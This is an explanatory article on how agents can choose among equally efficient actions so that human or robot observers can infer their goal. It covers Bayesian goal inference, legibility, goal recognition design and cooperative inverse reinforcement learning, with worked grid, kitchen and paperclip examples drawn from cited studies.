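# How actions can reveal a goal when the task alone does not

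## Why doing a task well can leave the goal unclear

Goal signalling through action means choosing how to carry out a task so that an observer can tell what the task is for. Researchers in cognitive science, robotics and automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions) study it because partners often work together without saying what they want, and a helper who guesses wrong wastes effort or spoils the result. A partner may learn very little about the goal from watching someone simply do the task well, because a good way of reaching one goal is often a good way of reaching another.

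Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *Guiding Inference*, describe an office worker who can take either of two hallways to the copy room. One goes only to the copy room, while the other also leads to the break room. If the two are equally short, the worker loses nothing by taking either. But a boss who is watching can tell that the worker is going to the copy room only if the worker takes the first hallway. If the worker takes the shared one, the boss is left wondering whether the worker is going for a coffee.

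A *goal* is the outcome a person or machine is trying to bring about. The *signaller* knows the goal and acts towards it in view of someone else. The *observer* does not know the goal and tries to infer it from the signaller's actions, usually in order to help. An action is *optimal* for a goal if no other available action would serve that goal better, given factors such as distance and time. When several actions are optimal, they are *task-equivalent*, meaning that the task gives the signaller no reason to prefer one of them. For example, taking either hallway to the copy room is optimal, so the two choices are task-equivalent.

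### Inferring a goal from an action

Before seeing anything, the observer gives each candidate goal some probability, the *prior*. After seeing an action she holds a revised probability, the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ the sum of the same product over all candidate goals

The term P(action | goal), the likelihood, is how often the observer would expect this action from someone with that goal. To estimate it, she needs a theory of how people act. The usual theory is that they act sensibly, so given a goal, an action that serves it well is more probable than one that serves it badly. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, take this assumption from what psychologists call the principle of rational action. In their model of a robot's reaching movements, the probability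 of a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost. The observer therefore favours goals for which the movement so far looks like part of an efficient route over those for which it would be a detour.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the same exponential form as one model of how an imperfect human chooses between separate actions. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the expected reward after taking it and β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, or evenly across the best actions if several tie.

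In the office case, suppose the boss starts by giving each room a probability of 0.5. The shared hallway is the only sensible way to the break room, so a worker going there always takes it, while a worker going to the copy room takes it half the time. When the boss sees someone enter the hallway, she should lower the probability of the copy room to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one third. If the worker is in fact going to the copy room, the route was a faultless choice, but it made the boss less confident in the correct answer.

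An observer who reasons in this way, assuming that the signaller is only doing the task, is a *literal observer*. Observers who expect the signaller to be informing them can infer more from the same action. People seem to revise their guesses roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In an experiment in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), some maps offered two candidate goals, only one of which was achievable. People's confidence in the achievable goal was 0.56 before any move, rose to 0.81 after a move towards it and fell to 0.24 after a move towards the other. A single move therefore changed the odds by a factor of three to four. Where one goal was easy and the other hard, a short pause for thought also raised confidence in the easy goal from 0.69 to 0.86. These figures support the direction of the inference, but do not by themselves show that people arrive at the exact posterior.

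### A shared kitchen

An observer who is also a helper has to act on an opinion about the goal, whereas the boss in the corridor only has to form one. Malik and colleagues designed a small cooking problem in which this matters. A human and a robot cook one meal together. A sandwich needs 1 unit of meat and 2 of bread; a tomato soup needs 1 of meat, 1 of bread and 2 of tomatoes. Only the human knows which dish she wants, and she cannot tell the robot directly. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish she wants and 0 otherwise.

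Suppose that the human ignores the robot and chooses as she would if she were cooking alone. For a sandwich she can start with meat or bread, and she picks evenly between them. For a soup any of the three ingredients will do, and she picks evenly among all three. If the robot begins with equal priors, her first choice has these effects:

| First ingredient | Probability if she wants a sandwich | Probability if she wants soup | Posterior for the sandwich |
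|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Bread | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The equal priors cancel, so bread gives a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. Tomatoes aren't used in the sandwich, so they immediately show that the goal is soup.

If the human wants each dish half the time, she starts with tomatoes, which reveal that she wants soup, in only one meal out of six. In the other five, the robot gives the sandwich a probability of 0.6. If it always bets on the likelier dish, it will be right in two meals out of three overall. A human who wants a sandwich has a harder time showing it than one who wants soup, because none of her optimal first moves raises that probability above 0.6. In Malik and colleagues' simulations with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, pairs in which the human chose in isolation failed to make the right dish up to 50% of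 the time, while pairs whose plans accounted for the robot's need to learn always made it.

If the human goes on cooking alone, the order of her ingredients begins to matter. If she adds meat after bread, the posterior probability that she is making a sandwich stays at 0.6, because a cook making either dish would choose meat half the time. If she adds bread after meat, it rises to 0.75, because a sandwich cook would then need only bread, while a soup cook might have chosen tomatoes. In both cases, the third ingredient shows which dish she is making.

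These numbers assume that the human chooses evenly among ingredients at each step. An observer could instead treat every complete order of preparation as equally likely, which is closer to the way Dragan and Srinivasa add up whole trajectories. A sandwich has 3 such orders, 2 of which begin with bread; a soup has 12, of which 3 do. Bread would then make the probability of a sandwich about 0.73. The numbers also change if the observer allows for slips. Suppose β = 2, waiting is not an option, and an ingredient has a value of 1 if it belongs in the dish and 0 if it doesn't. Tomatoes then make soup 0.84 probable rather than certain, and bread makes the sandwich 0.58 probable. In all three versions, tomatoes are strong evidence for soup and bread is weak evidence for the sandwich.

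### Equally good for one goal, or for every goal

A person who wants soup can start equally well with bread or tomatoes, but tomatoes would ruin a sandwich. Her first choice is therefore evidence of which meal she wants, and starting with the tomatoes makes her goal clearer without making the soup any harder to make. Similarly, the two hallways are equally good routes to the copy room, but one is a better route to the break room.

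Now suppose there are two identical bags of bread on the counter, one on the left and one on the right. Both serve any dish she might want equally well, so a literal observer can learn nothing about her goal from which one she opens. The observer calculates P(action | goal) from how well the action serves the goal. If two actions serve every candidate goal equally well, they have the same likelihood under every goal, and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for both. More careful calculation does not change this. The left-hand bag can mean "soup" only if the partners have a *convention*, a shared understanding that it does, and the recipes don't supply one.

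Whether the choice between two actions reveals anything about a goal depends on which goals are possible. If the human can only be making a sandwich or soup, meat and bread are both good first moves for both dishes. Taking either one moves the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.6 because the human did not take tomatoes, and her choice of bread over meat adds no information at this step. If she might also be making plain toast, which needs bread but no meat, that choice becomes informative too. To know what their actions reveal, someone has to consider the same alternative goals as their observer.

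### Measuring the ambiguity

The simplest measure counts the goals that remain possible. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) define a path as the opening part of a plan. They say that a path satisfies a goal if some plan that the agent might follow to that goal begins with it. In the kitchen, bread satisfies two goals and tomatoes satisfy one. The count ignores how likely each goal is. Bread followed by meat and meat followed by bread both leave two dishes possible, although the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.75.

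Tracking the posterior after each step keeps that difference. Royka and colleagues do this for people who move through a grid towards one of three fruits. Their model observer starts with equal priors, a cost of 1 per move and a reward of 10 for the target fruit, and calculates the probability of the true target after every move. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) allows for both approaches in a single score, which is higher when a plan leaves less ambiguity. The score can measure ambiguity by the number of remaining hypotheses about the agent, their probability or their similarity. Similarity is useful because a helper does not need to distinguish between two goals that call for the same help.

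Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicability?* that the final state may well reveal the goal, but too late for the observer to help. In Dragan and Srinivasa's definition, behaviour is more *legible* the more quickly and confidently an observer can infer the right goal while it is still under way. *Predictability* concerns the opposite inference, from a known goal to the behaviour an observer expects. A hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects can therefore be predictable but illegible.

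A third measure describes the environment instead of a single run of behaviour. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines *worst-case distinctiveness* as the length of the longest path that begins an optimal plan for at least two different goals. This is the longest an agent can act optimally without revealing its goal. The paper's example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, for domestic and international flights, on opposite sides of the far end. A passenger can walk four steps up the middle, on a shortest route to both gates, before she has to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. For a human cooking alone in the kitchen it is 2, because both recipes can start with meat and bread, in either order, but need different third ingredients.

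If a path leaves two goals open, so does every initial part of it. An optimal run therefore has an opening, possibly empty, that fits more than one goal, followed by a remainder that fits only one. Keren and colleagues use this to compute worst-case distinctiveness. They imagine two agents who start together, head for different goals, and receive a small discount for each step they share. The discount is too small to make leaving an optimal route worthwhile for either agent (in the airport, where the shortest route is 6 steps, it must be less than one sixth of the cost of a step). The lowest-cost joint plan therefore keeps them together for as long as possible, and the worst-case distinctiveness is the number of steps they take before they part.

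The result is an upper limit, and typical behaviour can fall well below it. Suppose the passenger chooses evenly between going up and going towards her gate whenever both are optimal. Her first step then reveals her gate half the time, and she walks all four ambiguous steps in only one trip in 16. On average, she takes just under one ambiguous step. The limit also depends on her wasting no steps. If she may exceed the shortest route by two steps, she can take six steps on the way to the far end of the middle line and still reach either gate within her allowance, so the measure rises to 6.

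One remedy is to change the hall. A single barrier in front of the entrance forces an optimal passenger to turn at once, which cuts the measure from 4 to 0 without lengthening anyone's shortest route. If passengers can waste two steps, that barrier has no effect and the designers need three barriers. Keren and colleagues change the building because they assume keyhole recognition, in which the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to being understood. In intended recognition, the agent wants the observer to identify its goal, so a passenger can reveal her gate without a barrier by turning towards it on her first step, which doesn't lengthen her walk.

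## Choosing the clearest of several equally good actions

A passenger who turns towards her gate on her first step lets clarity break a tie between equally short routes. A signaller can follow the same procedure in any task where she can list the options:

1. List the optimal actions for each goal that the observer might have in mind.
2. Keep only the actions on the true goal's list.
3. For each of these, work out the posterior that a literal observer would give to the true goal.
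4. Take the action with the highest posterior. If several tie, or if none settles the matter, compare what each would allow on the following steps.

The procedure puts the task first, so an action that does the job even slightly worse than the best never reaches step 3, however much it would reveal. An *efficient signal* is an action that passes step 2 and makes the goal clearer than another action on the list would.

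### A target to the right and a rival below

Royka and colleagues give an example on a grid where a player moves one square at a time to collect a fruit. The target is 5 squares to the right of the start and 3 squares down. Another fruit lies 4 squares straight down. Any route to the target that mixes five moves right with three moves down takes eight moves, and there are 56 such routes. Only one shortest route leads to the other fruit. If the observer gives the two fruits equal priors and expects the player to choose evenly among good moves, the first move has these effects:

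| First move | Probability if she wants the target | Probability if she wants the other fruit | Posterior for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

Moving right immediately reveals which fruit the player wants. Moving down is just as good a way to reach the target, since the whole route still takes only eight moves, but it makes the observer think the player probably wants the other fruit. If she keeps going down, the posterior for the target falls to 1/5 and then to 1/9. By then she is level with the target and has to turn right, so her fourth move reveals her goal.

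The exact figures depend on the observer's model, but the player should move right in every version. Of the 56 routes, 21 begin with a move down, so if the observer treats all routes as equally likely, that move leaves the target with a probability of 3/11, or about 0.27. If the observer allows for slips, using the exponential rule with β = 1 and counting a move in the wrong direction as two wasted steps, the target's probability is 0.82 after a move right and 0.38 after a move down.

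### When an efficient signal exists

An action rules out a rival without any loss only if it is optimal for the true goal and not for the rival, as moving right is here. With more than one rival, a single action rules them all out only if it is optimal for none of them. Suppose the grid also has a third fruit, 6 squares straight to the right of the start. Moving right would rule out the fruit below but not the one on the right, and moving down would do the opposite. Either move leaves the target's probability at one third, where it began. The player needs to move once right and once down, in either order, to rule out both rivals.

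In the kitchen where a human and a robot cook together, the condition holds for soup because tomatoes are a good first move for soup but not for the sandwich. It fails for the sandwich because both of its good first moves, meat and bread, are also good for soup.

Choosing meat or bread still raises the probability of the sandwich to 0.6, because a sandwich cook has fewer good moves to choose from. In general, an action that is optimal for two goals is stronger evidence for the goal with fewer optimal actions, provided the observer expects each of a goal's optimal actions to be equally likely. On the fruit grid this works against the signaller, because down is one of two good moves towards the target but the only good move towards the rival.

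This kind of evidence is fragile because it depends on how the observer counts the options. If there are two identical bags of bread on the counter and the observer counts them separately, a sandwich cook has three good first moves and a soup cook has four. Taking the meat first then gives the sandwich a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.6, even though the recipes haven't changed. Taking the tomatoes first still identifies the soup, however many bags there are, because the sandwich doesn't use them.

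Looking ahead to the second move can break a tie between first moves. Meat and bread are equally clear as first moves for a sandwich. If a human cooking alone starts with bread, she can then add the second unit of bread, which no soup cook would do, so the observer is certain after two moves. If she starts with meat, no second move can make the observer certain. She should therefore add both units of bread first. This helps only if the observer can wait for the second move. In the game that Malik and colleagues designed, the human and the robot act at the same time, so the robot has to choose its second ingredient before it sees hers.

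The number of action sequences to compare grows quickly as tasks get longer. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, point out that a plan may become less legible from one step to the next, so the clearest opening of a given length may not begin with the clearest shorter one. They use a standard planning program to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal rather than searching every sequence. After each step of a plan, a model observer estimates the probability of each goal by comparing the cost of the best plan for that goal with the cost of the best plan for it that also contains the actions seen so far. The method then picks the plan with the highest average legibility after subtracting a penalty for length.

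Their results suggest that choosing the clearest of the efficient plans may not make the goal much clearer in many ordinary planning problems. They tested nine standard domains, including logistics, stacking blocks and a kitchen, with four candidate goals in each problem. With no penalty for length, the chosen plans were on average 31% to 54% more legible than an optimal plan, but also 36% to 109% longer. With a penalty heavy enough to keep plans at about the optimal length, the average gain in legibility was only 1% to 2%. The method samples plans rather than examining every optimal one, so it may have missed clearer plans of the same length. The gain also depends on which four goals the observer has in mind.

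### People signalling along shortest routes

Royka and colleagues tested whether people choose an efficient signal when one is available. They recruited 80 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant completed eight rounds on grids of 7 by 15 squares. Each grid contained three fruits and some rocks that blocked the way. One fruit was the target, and moving over the others had no effect.

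In the *alone* condition, participants only had to reach the target. In the *signalling* condition, the researchers also told them that other people would later watch their route, one move at a time, and try to guess the target as quickly as possible. On the easy grids, a single well-chosen move could show which fruit was the target. On the difficult grids, every efficient pair of opening moves was consistent with two fruits, so a signaller needed longer to make the target clear.

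Across both conditions, 604 of the 640 routes (94.38%) were as short as possible. Signallers did not take significantly longer routes than people playing alone (the estimated difference was 0.025 of a move, p = .832), and routes were not significantly longer on the difficult grids either. The few signallers who wasted moves mostly seem to have made mistakes, such as going too far and turning back, whereas people in some earlier studies deliberately exaggerated their movements. Everyone in the signalling condition said afterwards that they had tried to make the target easier to guess.

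To test whether the signallers' routes were clearer, the researchers ran the 604 efficient routes through a model of a literal observer. The model assigned the true target a significantly higher probability when the route came from a signaller. In the fitted statistical model, this advantage starts at 0.160 and shrinks by 0.022 with each step, so it disappears after about seven steps. Some narrowing is expected, since anyone who walks to a fruit eventually makes their target obvious. The advantage was larger on the easy grids.

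People chose differently when they expected an observer, and doing so took almost no extra moves. This agrees with earlier experiments that compared showing a task with just doing it. The model predicts that these choices help the observer, but the experiment didn't test this because nobody guessed the targets. Models of this kind have closely matched human guesses in similar grids. The statistical analysis treats the routes as independent, although one person could contribute eight of them, so the result may look more certain than it is. Because Royka and colleagues designed the grids to contain efficient signals, the experiment can't show how often everyday tasks offer them.

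In a second experiment, 41 new participants watched videos of 24 of the routes, three from each grid and all as short as possible. They rated each route from 0 (sure that the player had been alone) to 1 (sure that the player had been signalling). Royka and colleagues compared each route's average rating with the share of its uses that came from the signalling condition. The correlation was r = .65 (p < .001), though with only 24 routes, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.83. The share is also a crude measure, because a route taken only once, by a signaller, gets the same perfect score as a route taken by twenty signallers and nobody else.

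The main limit is that the researchers told the raters, before showing them any routes, that there were two versions of the game and that in one of them the player was trying to make the target obvious. The raters only had to decide which of the two explanations suited a route better. A boss who sees someone take the hallway to the copy room has no such prompt, and the route makes sense even if the worker has no wish to inform her. Royka and colleagues accept that people might not think of signalling on their own when an action is efficient. They suggest that seeing someone act clearly and repeatedly in different situations might prompt the thought.

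### Doing the revealing steps first

Many tasks fix which steps a person must take but not their order, so she can start with the steps that rule out other goals. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), a study of legible behaviour in teams, gives the joint assembly of a cabinet with drawers as an example of collaboration. Suppose a worker on such a team will build either a cabinet or open shelves. Both need four boards, and the cabinet also needs four frame parts, while the shelves need four brackets. She fetches one part per trip, so either job takes eight trips in any order.

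If she wants the cabinet and fetches the boards first, her partner learns nothing for four trips, because someone building the shelves would be just as likely to do so. If she fetched a frame part first, he would know her goal after one trip, provided he never expects mistakes. But suppose he thinks that on one trip in ten she mistakenly picks up a part that only the other job needs, and that otherwise she is equally likely to choose any of the parts she still has to fetch. After the first frame part, he would give the cabinet a probability of 0.82. If she then collects the remaining frame parts before any boards, the probability rises to 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The later parts add less, partly because a worker choosing at random would probably have picked up a board by then.

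Collecting the frame parts first is an efficient signal only if the order doesn't affect the work. If the boards must be in place before the frame can go on, and there is no room to store parts, she has to fetch the boards first and her partner has to wait. Each rule about what must come first leaves her fewer orders that could inform him.

### Changing the layout so that goals separate sooner

When the good actions for two goals overlap, someone who controls the surroundings may be able to change them so that the actions differ. Goal recognition design aims to do this, and in the airport hall one barrier was enough.

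A badly placed barrier can keep a player's goal ambiguous for longer. In the grid with two fruits, a player taking a shortest route can make at most three moves, all down, before revealing which fruit she wants. A designer might put a rock directly below the start so that anyone who wants the target has to begin by moving right. But a player who wants the lower fruit now has to go around the rock, which takes six moves instead of four, and she may also begin by moving right. One move right followed by three down can then begin a shortest route to either fruit, so the longest ambiguous opening grows from three moves to four.

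A better design puts a wall along the right-hand side of the three squares below the start. A player who wants the target now needs at least ten moves if she goes down first, so every shortest route begins with a move to the right. The route to the lower fruit is still straight down. The first move always reveals the goal, and neither fruit is further away than before. A wall with a gap would not be enough, because a player could go down as far as the gap and still reach the target in eight moves.

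Finding good changes by trial becomes slow in larger environments. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, speed up the search by first computing the good plans for each goal and then considering only changes that affect those plans. Their method can also be used to hide goals. In a grid laid out like the airport hall, removing four of the available moves forces an agent to take four steps before its goal can become apparent. A designer can therefore prevent an agent from signalling its goal efficiently, as well as make such signals unnecessary.

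Most of this work assumes that agents take shortest routes, which people often don't. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, recorded 200 online workers finding their way through 6 by 6 grids. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of the moves in a test set, while a neural network trained on other people's moves predicted 84%. The researchers then used the network to redesign 30 new grids, making up to 20 changes to each, and compared the redesigned grids with the originals and two other kinds of redesign.

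Another 200 workers each saw one version of the 30 grids. On the grids redesigned with the network, people heading for different goals generally shared fewer moves, and a Bayesian program identified their goals more accurately from the early part of their routes. The program's results may have favoured those grids because it relied on the same network that had guided the redesign. The count of shared moves is better evidence because it doesn't rely on the network. However, 20 changes is a lot for a grid of 36 squares, and few real buildings would allow so many.

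*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rearrange objects on a table so that a robot arm can work out which one a person is steering it towards with a joystick. For each pair of objects, the method calculates how much more efficient the arm's path is for reaching the intended object than for reaching the other, then subtracts an allowance for shaky steering. It looks for the layout that makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible. If that margin is positive, the robot should identify the right object at least 95% of the time, provided that the paper's simplified model of steering holds. The allowance grows with the number of objects, from 1.64 standard deviations for two to 2.45 for eight.

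The method was tested in simulation, with a program in place of the person. The table compares the average of 30 random layouts with the best layout the method found.

| Objects to choose from | Seconds until the robot decides, random layouts | Seconds, best layout | Correct, random layouts | Correct, best layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (breakfast) | 6.1 | 5.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 (desk) | 6.9 | 9.4 | 91% | 100% |
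| 3 (breakfast) | 9.9 | 9.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 (kitchen) | 7.7 | 5.1 | 93% | 100% |
| 5 (meal) | 12.5 | 10.6 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 (blocks and cylinders) | 10.9 | 9.6 | 25% | 54% |

Accuracy improved in every scene where it could, but on the desk the robot took longer to decide. With eight objects, even the best layout had a negative margin, so the guarantee did not apply, and the robot was wrong almost half the time. The evaluation also somewhat favors the method because it compares one carefully selected layout with an average. The best of the 30 random layouts would have been a harder test.

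## Deciding when a costlier action is worth its price

When none of the equally good actions makes the goal clear enough, the signaller may have to use a *costly signal*, an action that makes the goal clearer but does the task less well than another available action. Someone carrying boxes might walk a few steps out of her way so that her partner can see which room she is heading for. If the two have a *common interest*, meaning that the same outcome rewards both, a step he wastes matters as much as a step she wastes. She can therefore compare the extra steps she takes directly with those he would waste by heading to the wrong room.

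Let p be the chance that the partner acts rightly after the plain action, and q his chance after the clear one. A wrong act costs L more than a right one, and the clear action costs c more than the plain one. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L after the plain action and c + (1 − q) × L after the clear one. The clear action is better when

(q − p) × L > c

Suppose that the partner guesses right 60% of the time after a plain action and every time after a clear one, and that a wrong guess wastes 5 steps. The plain action then wastes 0.4 × 5 = 2 steps on average, so the clear action is worth up to 2 extra steps. A one-step detour saves one step on average, and a three-step detour wastes one. If the partner guessed right only 80% of the time after the clear action, it would be worth at most 1 extra step. The extra steps, c, have to include everything that the clear action delays. If the partner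 stands idle during a two-step detour and his time counts as much as the actor's, the detour adds four steps.

A partner's chance of acting rightly can differ from his posterior probability for the true goal. Suppose he always acts on the likelier of two goals. If he gives the true goal a probability of 0.6, he will always act rightly, so raising it to 1 gains nothing. If he gives it 0.4, he will always act wrongly, and a signal that moves him past 0.5 is worth up to 5 steps. The 60% figure suits a signaller who doesn't know which way her partner leans, or a partner who sometimes acts on the less likely goal.

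### Time, prior beliefs and the option of asking

The price worth paying for a fully clear action changes with the situation:

| Situation | Chance of a right act without the signal | Cost of a wrong guess | Most the signal is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60% | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| A mistake can waste only 2 steps | 60% | 2 steps | 0.8 steps |
| The partner already expects the right goal | 90% | 5 steps | 0.5 steps |
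| The partner expects the wrong goal | 20% | 5 steps | 4 steps |
| The partner can wait 1 step and then be sure | 60% if he guesses | 5 steps | 1 step |
| The partner can ask, which takes half a step | 60% if he guesses | 5 steps | 0.5 steps |

A signal is usually worth more at the start of a job than near the end, because a partner who mistakes the goal can waste only the steps that remain. It is worth less if the task itself will soon reveal the goal, since the partner can then correct the mistake.

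A strong prior in favour of the wrong goal makes a signal more valuable, but may also mean that no available action would convince the observer. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a human and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks already stand in a stack. The human places the third and the robot the fourth. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape has no third layer, so a human who wants it has to place her block at the side. If a literal robot gives the low shape a prior of b, its posterior for that shape after seeing a block at the side is 2b ÷ (1 + b). A prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.67, but a prior of 0.2 gives only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape.

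When the prior is below one third, the human can do nothing to get the low shape. Placing her own block on top would only build the tall shape sooner. None of her actions would make the robot more likely to act correctly, so extra effort isn't justified under the test.

A partner who can wait can sometimes lose fewer steps that way than by guessing. In the original example, guessing wastes 2 steps on average, so he should wait if one step of waiting will reveal the goal. The signal then saves him only that one step. If his guess is already right 90% of the time, guessing wastes half a step on average, which is less than he would lose by waiting. The same reasoning applies to asking, provided that he understands the answer.

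Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this point in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, for a human and an AI assistant who want the same outcome. If both can freely send messages rich enough to share everything they know, at least one of their best joint strategies never requires the human to give up immediate reward just to inform the assistant. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes time and effort, and that the two sides sometimes fail to understand each other. The assistant's questions also become tiresome when it has many decisions to make.

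### One reward, known only to the human

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this trade-off as a game played by a human and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward someone is pursuing from her behaviour. It usually assumes that she behaves as she would if nobody were learning from her. In the cooperative version, she can take the learner into account.

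The game starts with a situation and a goal drawn at random from probabilities that both players know. Only the human sees the goal. At each step, both players see the situation, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal. Neither gets anything extra for teaching or learning, so the human has a reason to teach only because a better-informed robot increases the reward for both. Researchers now usually call this kind of game an *assistance game*.

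Finding the best pair of strategies looks difficult because the human must consider what the robot will infer, which depends on what the robot expects her to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator that sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule with one entry for each goal, such as "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich". The human follows the entry for her actual goal. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can use Bayes' theorem to update its belief about the goal after seeing her action.

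The two players' problem is now a single planning problem over beliefs, for which standard methods exist. The hidden state is only the current situation and the goal, and the robot can play optimally by tracking the situation and its own posterior. Signalling needs no special treatment, because a rule that prescribes different actions for different goals will inform the robot, and the planner selects such a rule if the robot's better choices later make up for any reward lost now.

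The number of rules grows quickly with the number of recipes. A cook who can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing has 4 possible actions, which gives 4² = 16 rules for two recipes and 4,096 for six. The planner must combine each rule with each of the robot's 4 actions. Malik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the human knows everything, which lets them calculate her best action for each goal directly, given any plan the robot might follow. The planner then has to search only over the robot's actions. In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time to find the best plan from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. The new method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, provided that her errors depend on how good each option is.

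### The best demonstrator may not be the best teammate

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It doesn't know how much the human values paperclips relative to staples, and starts by treating every balance between the two as equally likely.

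Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and each staple 0.51. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two staples. A robot that took this choice literally would learn that she prefers staples, but not by how much. It would estimate the value of a staple at 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, and make 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally.

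| Human makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 so that the robot's work is worth 4.1 more. The signal is worthwhile because her loss is limited to two items, while the robot applies what it learns to a hundred.

She shouldn't always make one of each. If a paperclip were worth 0.40 and a staple 0.60, 90 staples would be worth 54 and the mixed batch only 50, so she would give up 0.2 and lead the robot to a worse choice. Making one of each is best when a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone demonstrating only her own preference would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this difference to prove that even if a robot expects expert demonstrations,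 giving one isn't always the best way to teach it.

If every preference is equally likely, the signal in this example is worth sending about 11% of the time, and it raises the average total value only from 69 to about 69.27, or 0.4%. The proof shows that sending a costly signal can be worthwhile, but the example doesn't settle how often the gain is large.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the possible benefit was larger. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. Halfway through, the program moved the robot to a random position and left it to act on what it had learned. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. The instructive demonstrator weighed the reward of a path against how well it represented the areas that mattered. In one example, it visited two valuable areas,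 which gave the robot a much better picture of the whole grid.

The researchers compared the two demonstrators on 500 random sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 features determining each square's value. They measured how much reward the robot lost because its estimate was imperfect, how far its expected behaviour differed from the ideal, and how far its estimated rewards were from the true ones. The instructive demonstrations led to better results on all three measures (p < .0001). They worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly good but not perfect. The robot learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, many different preferences often predicted the same path.

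The main measure counts what the robot lost after the demonstration and leaves out what the human gave up during it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of the benefit, but it doesn't by itself show that the benefit exceeded what the human gave up. The human was also simulated and knew how the robot would learn.

### Solving the shared kitchen

The two dishes in the shared kitchen are a sandwich (1 meat, 2 bread) and soup (1 meat, 1 bread, 2 tomatoes). In the best joint solution that Malik and colleagues found, the robot starts with meat. The human starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing on her first turn if she wants a sandwich. The robot can then infer which dish to help with, and the pair always makes it.

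Malik and colleagues call the wait pure signalling. They reason that waiting is a poor choice for someone cooking alone, but that preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. Waiting does delay a lone cook, because a sandwich takes her three turns even if she starts at once. Malik and colleagues don't work out whether it also delays the team. The following analysis uses their rules but is not part of their paper.

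Two cooks have four slots over two turns, and a sandwich needs only three units. One slot is therefore spare, and the human can spend it waiting. After the robot has prepared the meat, both cooks add bread on the second turn, and the sandwich is ready as early as it could have been. Soup needs all four slots, so waiting would make it impossible to finish in time. Assuming that the ingredients must match the recipe exactly, the human's first choice leaves these dishes possible:

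| Human's first choice | Prepared after one turn | Sandwich possible by turn two | Soup possible by turn two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Meat, tomatoes | No | Yes |
| Bread | Meat, bread | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Meat | Yes | No |

Over two turns, waiting leaves the team no worse off and rules out the other dish, so it is an efficient signal. It is "pure signalling" in the sense that it adds nothing to the sandwich, but the label is misleading if it suggests that the team sacrifices something.

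The human may not need to wait. Suppose the robot expects her to start with tomatoes if she wants soup. If she starts with bread, the robot can conclude that she wants a sandwich and add the second unit of bread. The pair succeeds every time, just as it does when she waits. But bread indicates a sandwich only because of what the robot expects. A different pair could also succeed every time if the human started with bread for soup and waited for a sandwich, and bread would then indicate soup. Waiting has the advantage that a robot can interpret it from the recipes and the deadline alone.

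The conclusion depends partly on the number of turns. Malik and colleagues state a two-turn limit only for their later pilot study with people, but their simulations probably used the same limit. The highest value they report for the kitchen in one comparison of methods is 0.9025, or 0.95 × 0.95, which would fit a reward that loses 5% of its value on each of two turns. With more turns, waiting still wouldn't delay the sandwich, since two cooks need two turns for three units anyway. But waiting would delay the soup by only one turn, so it would be weaker evidence.

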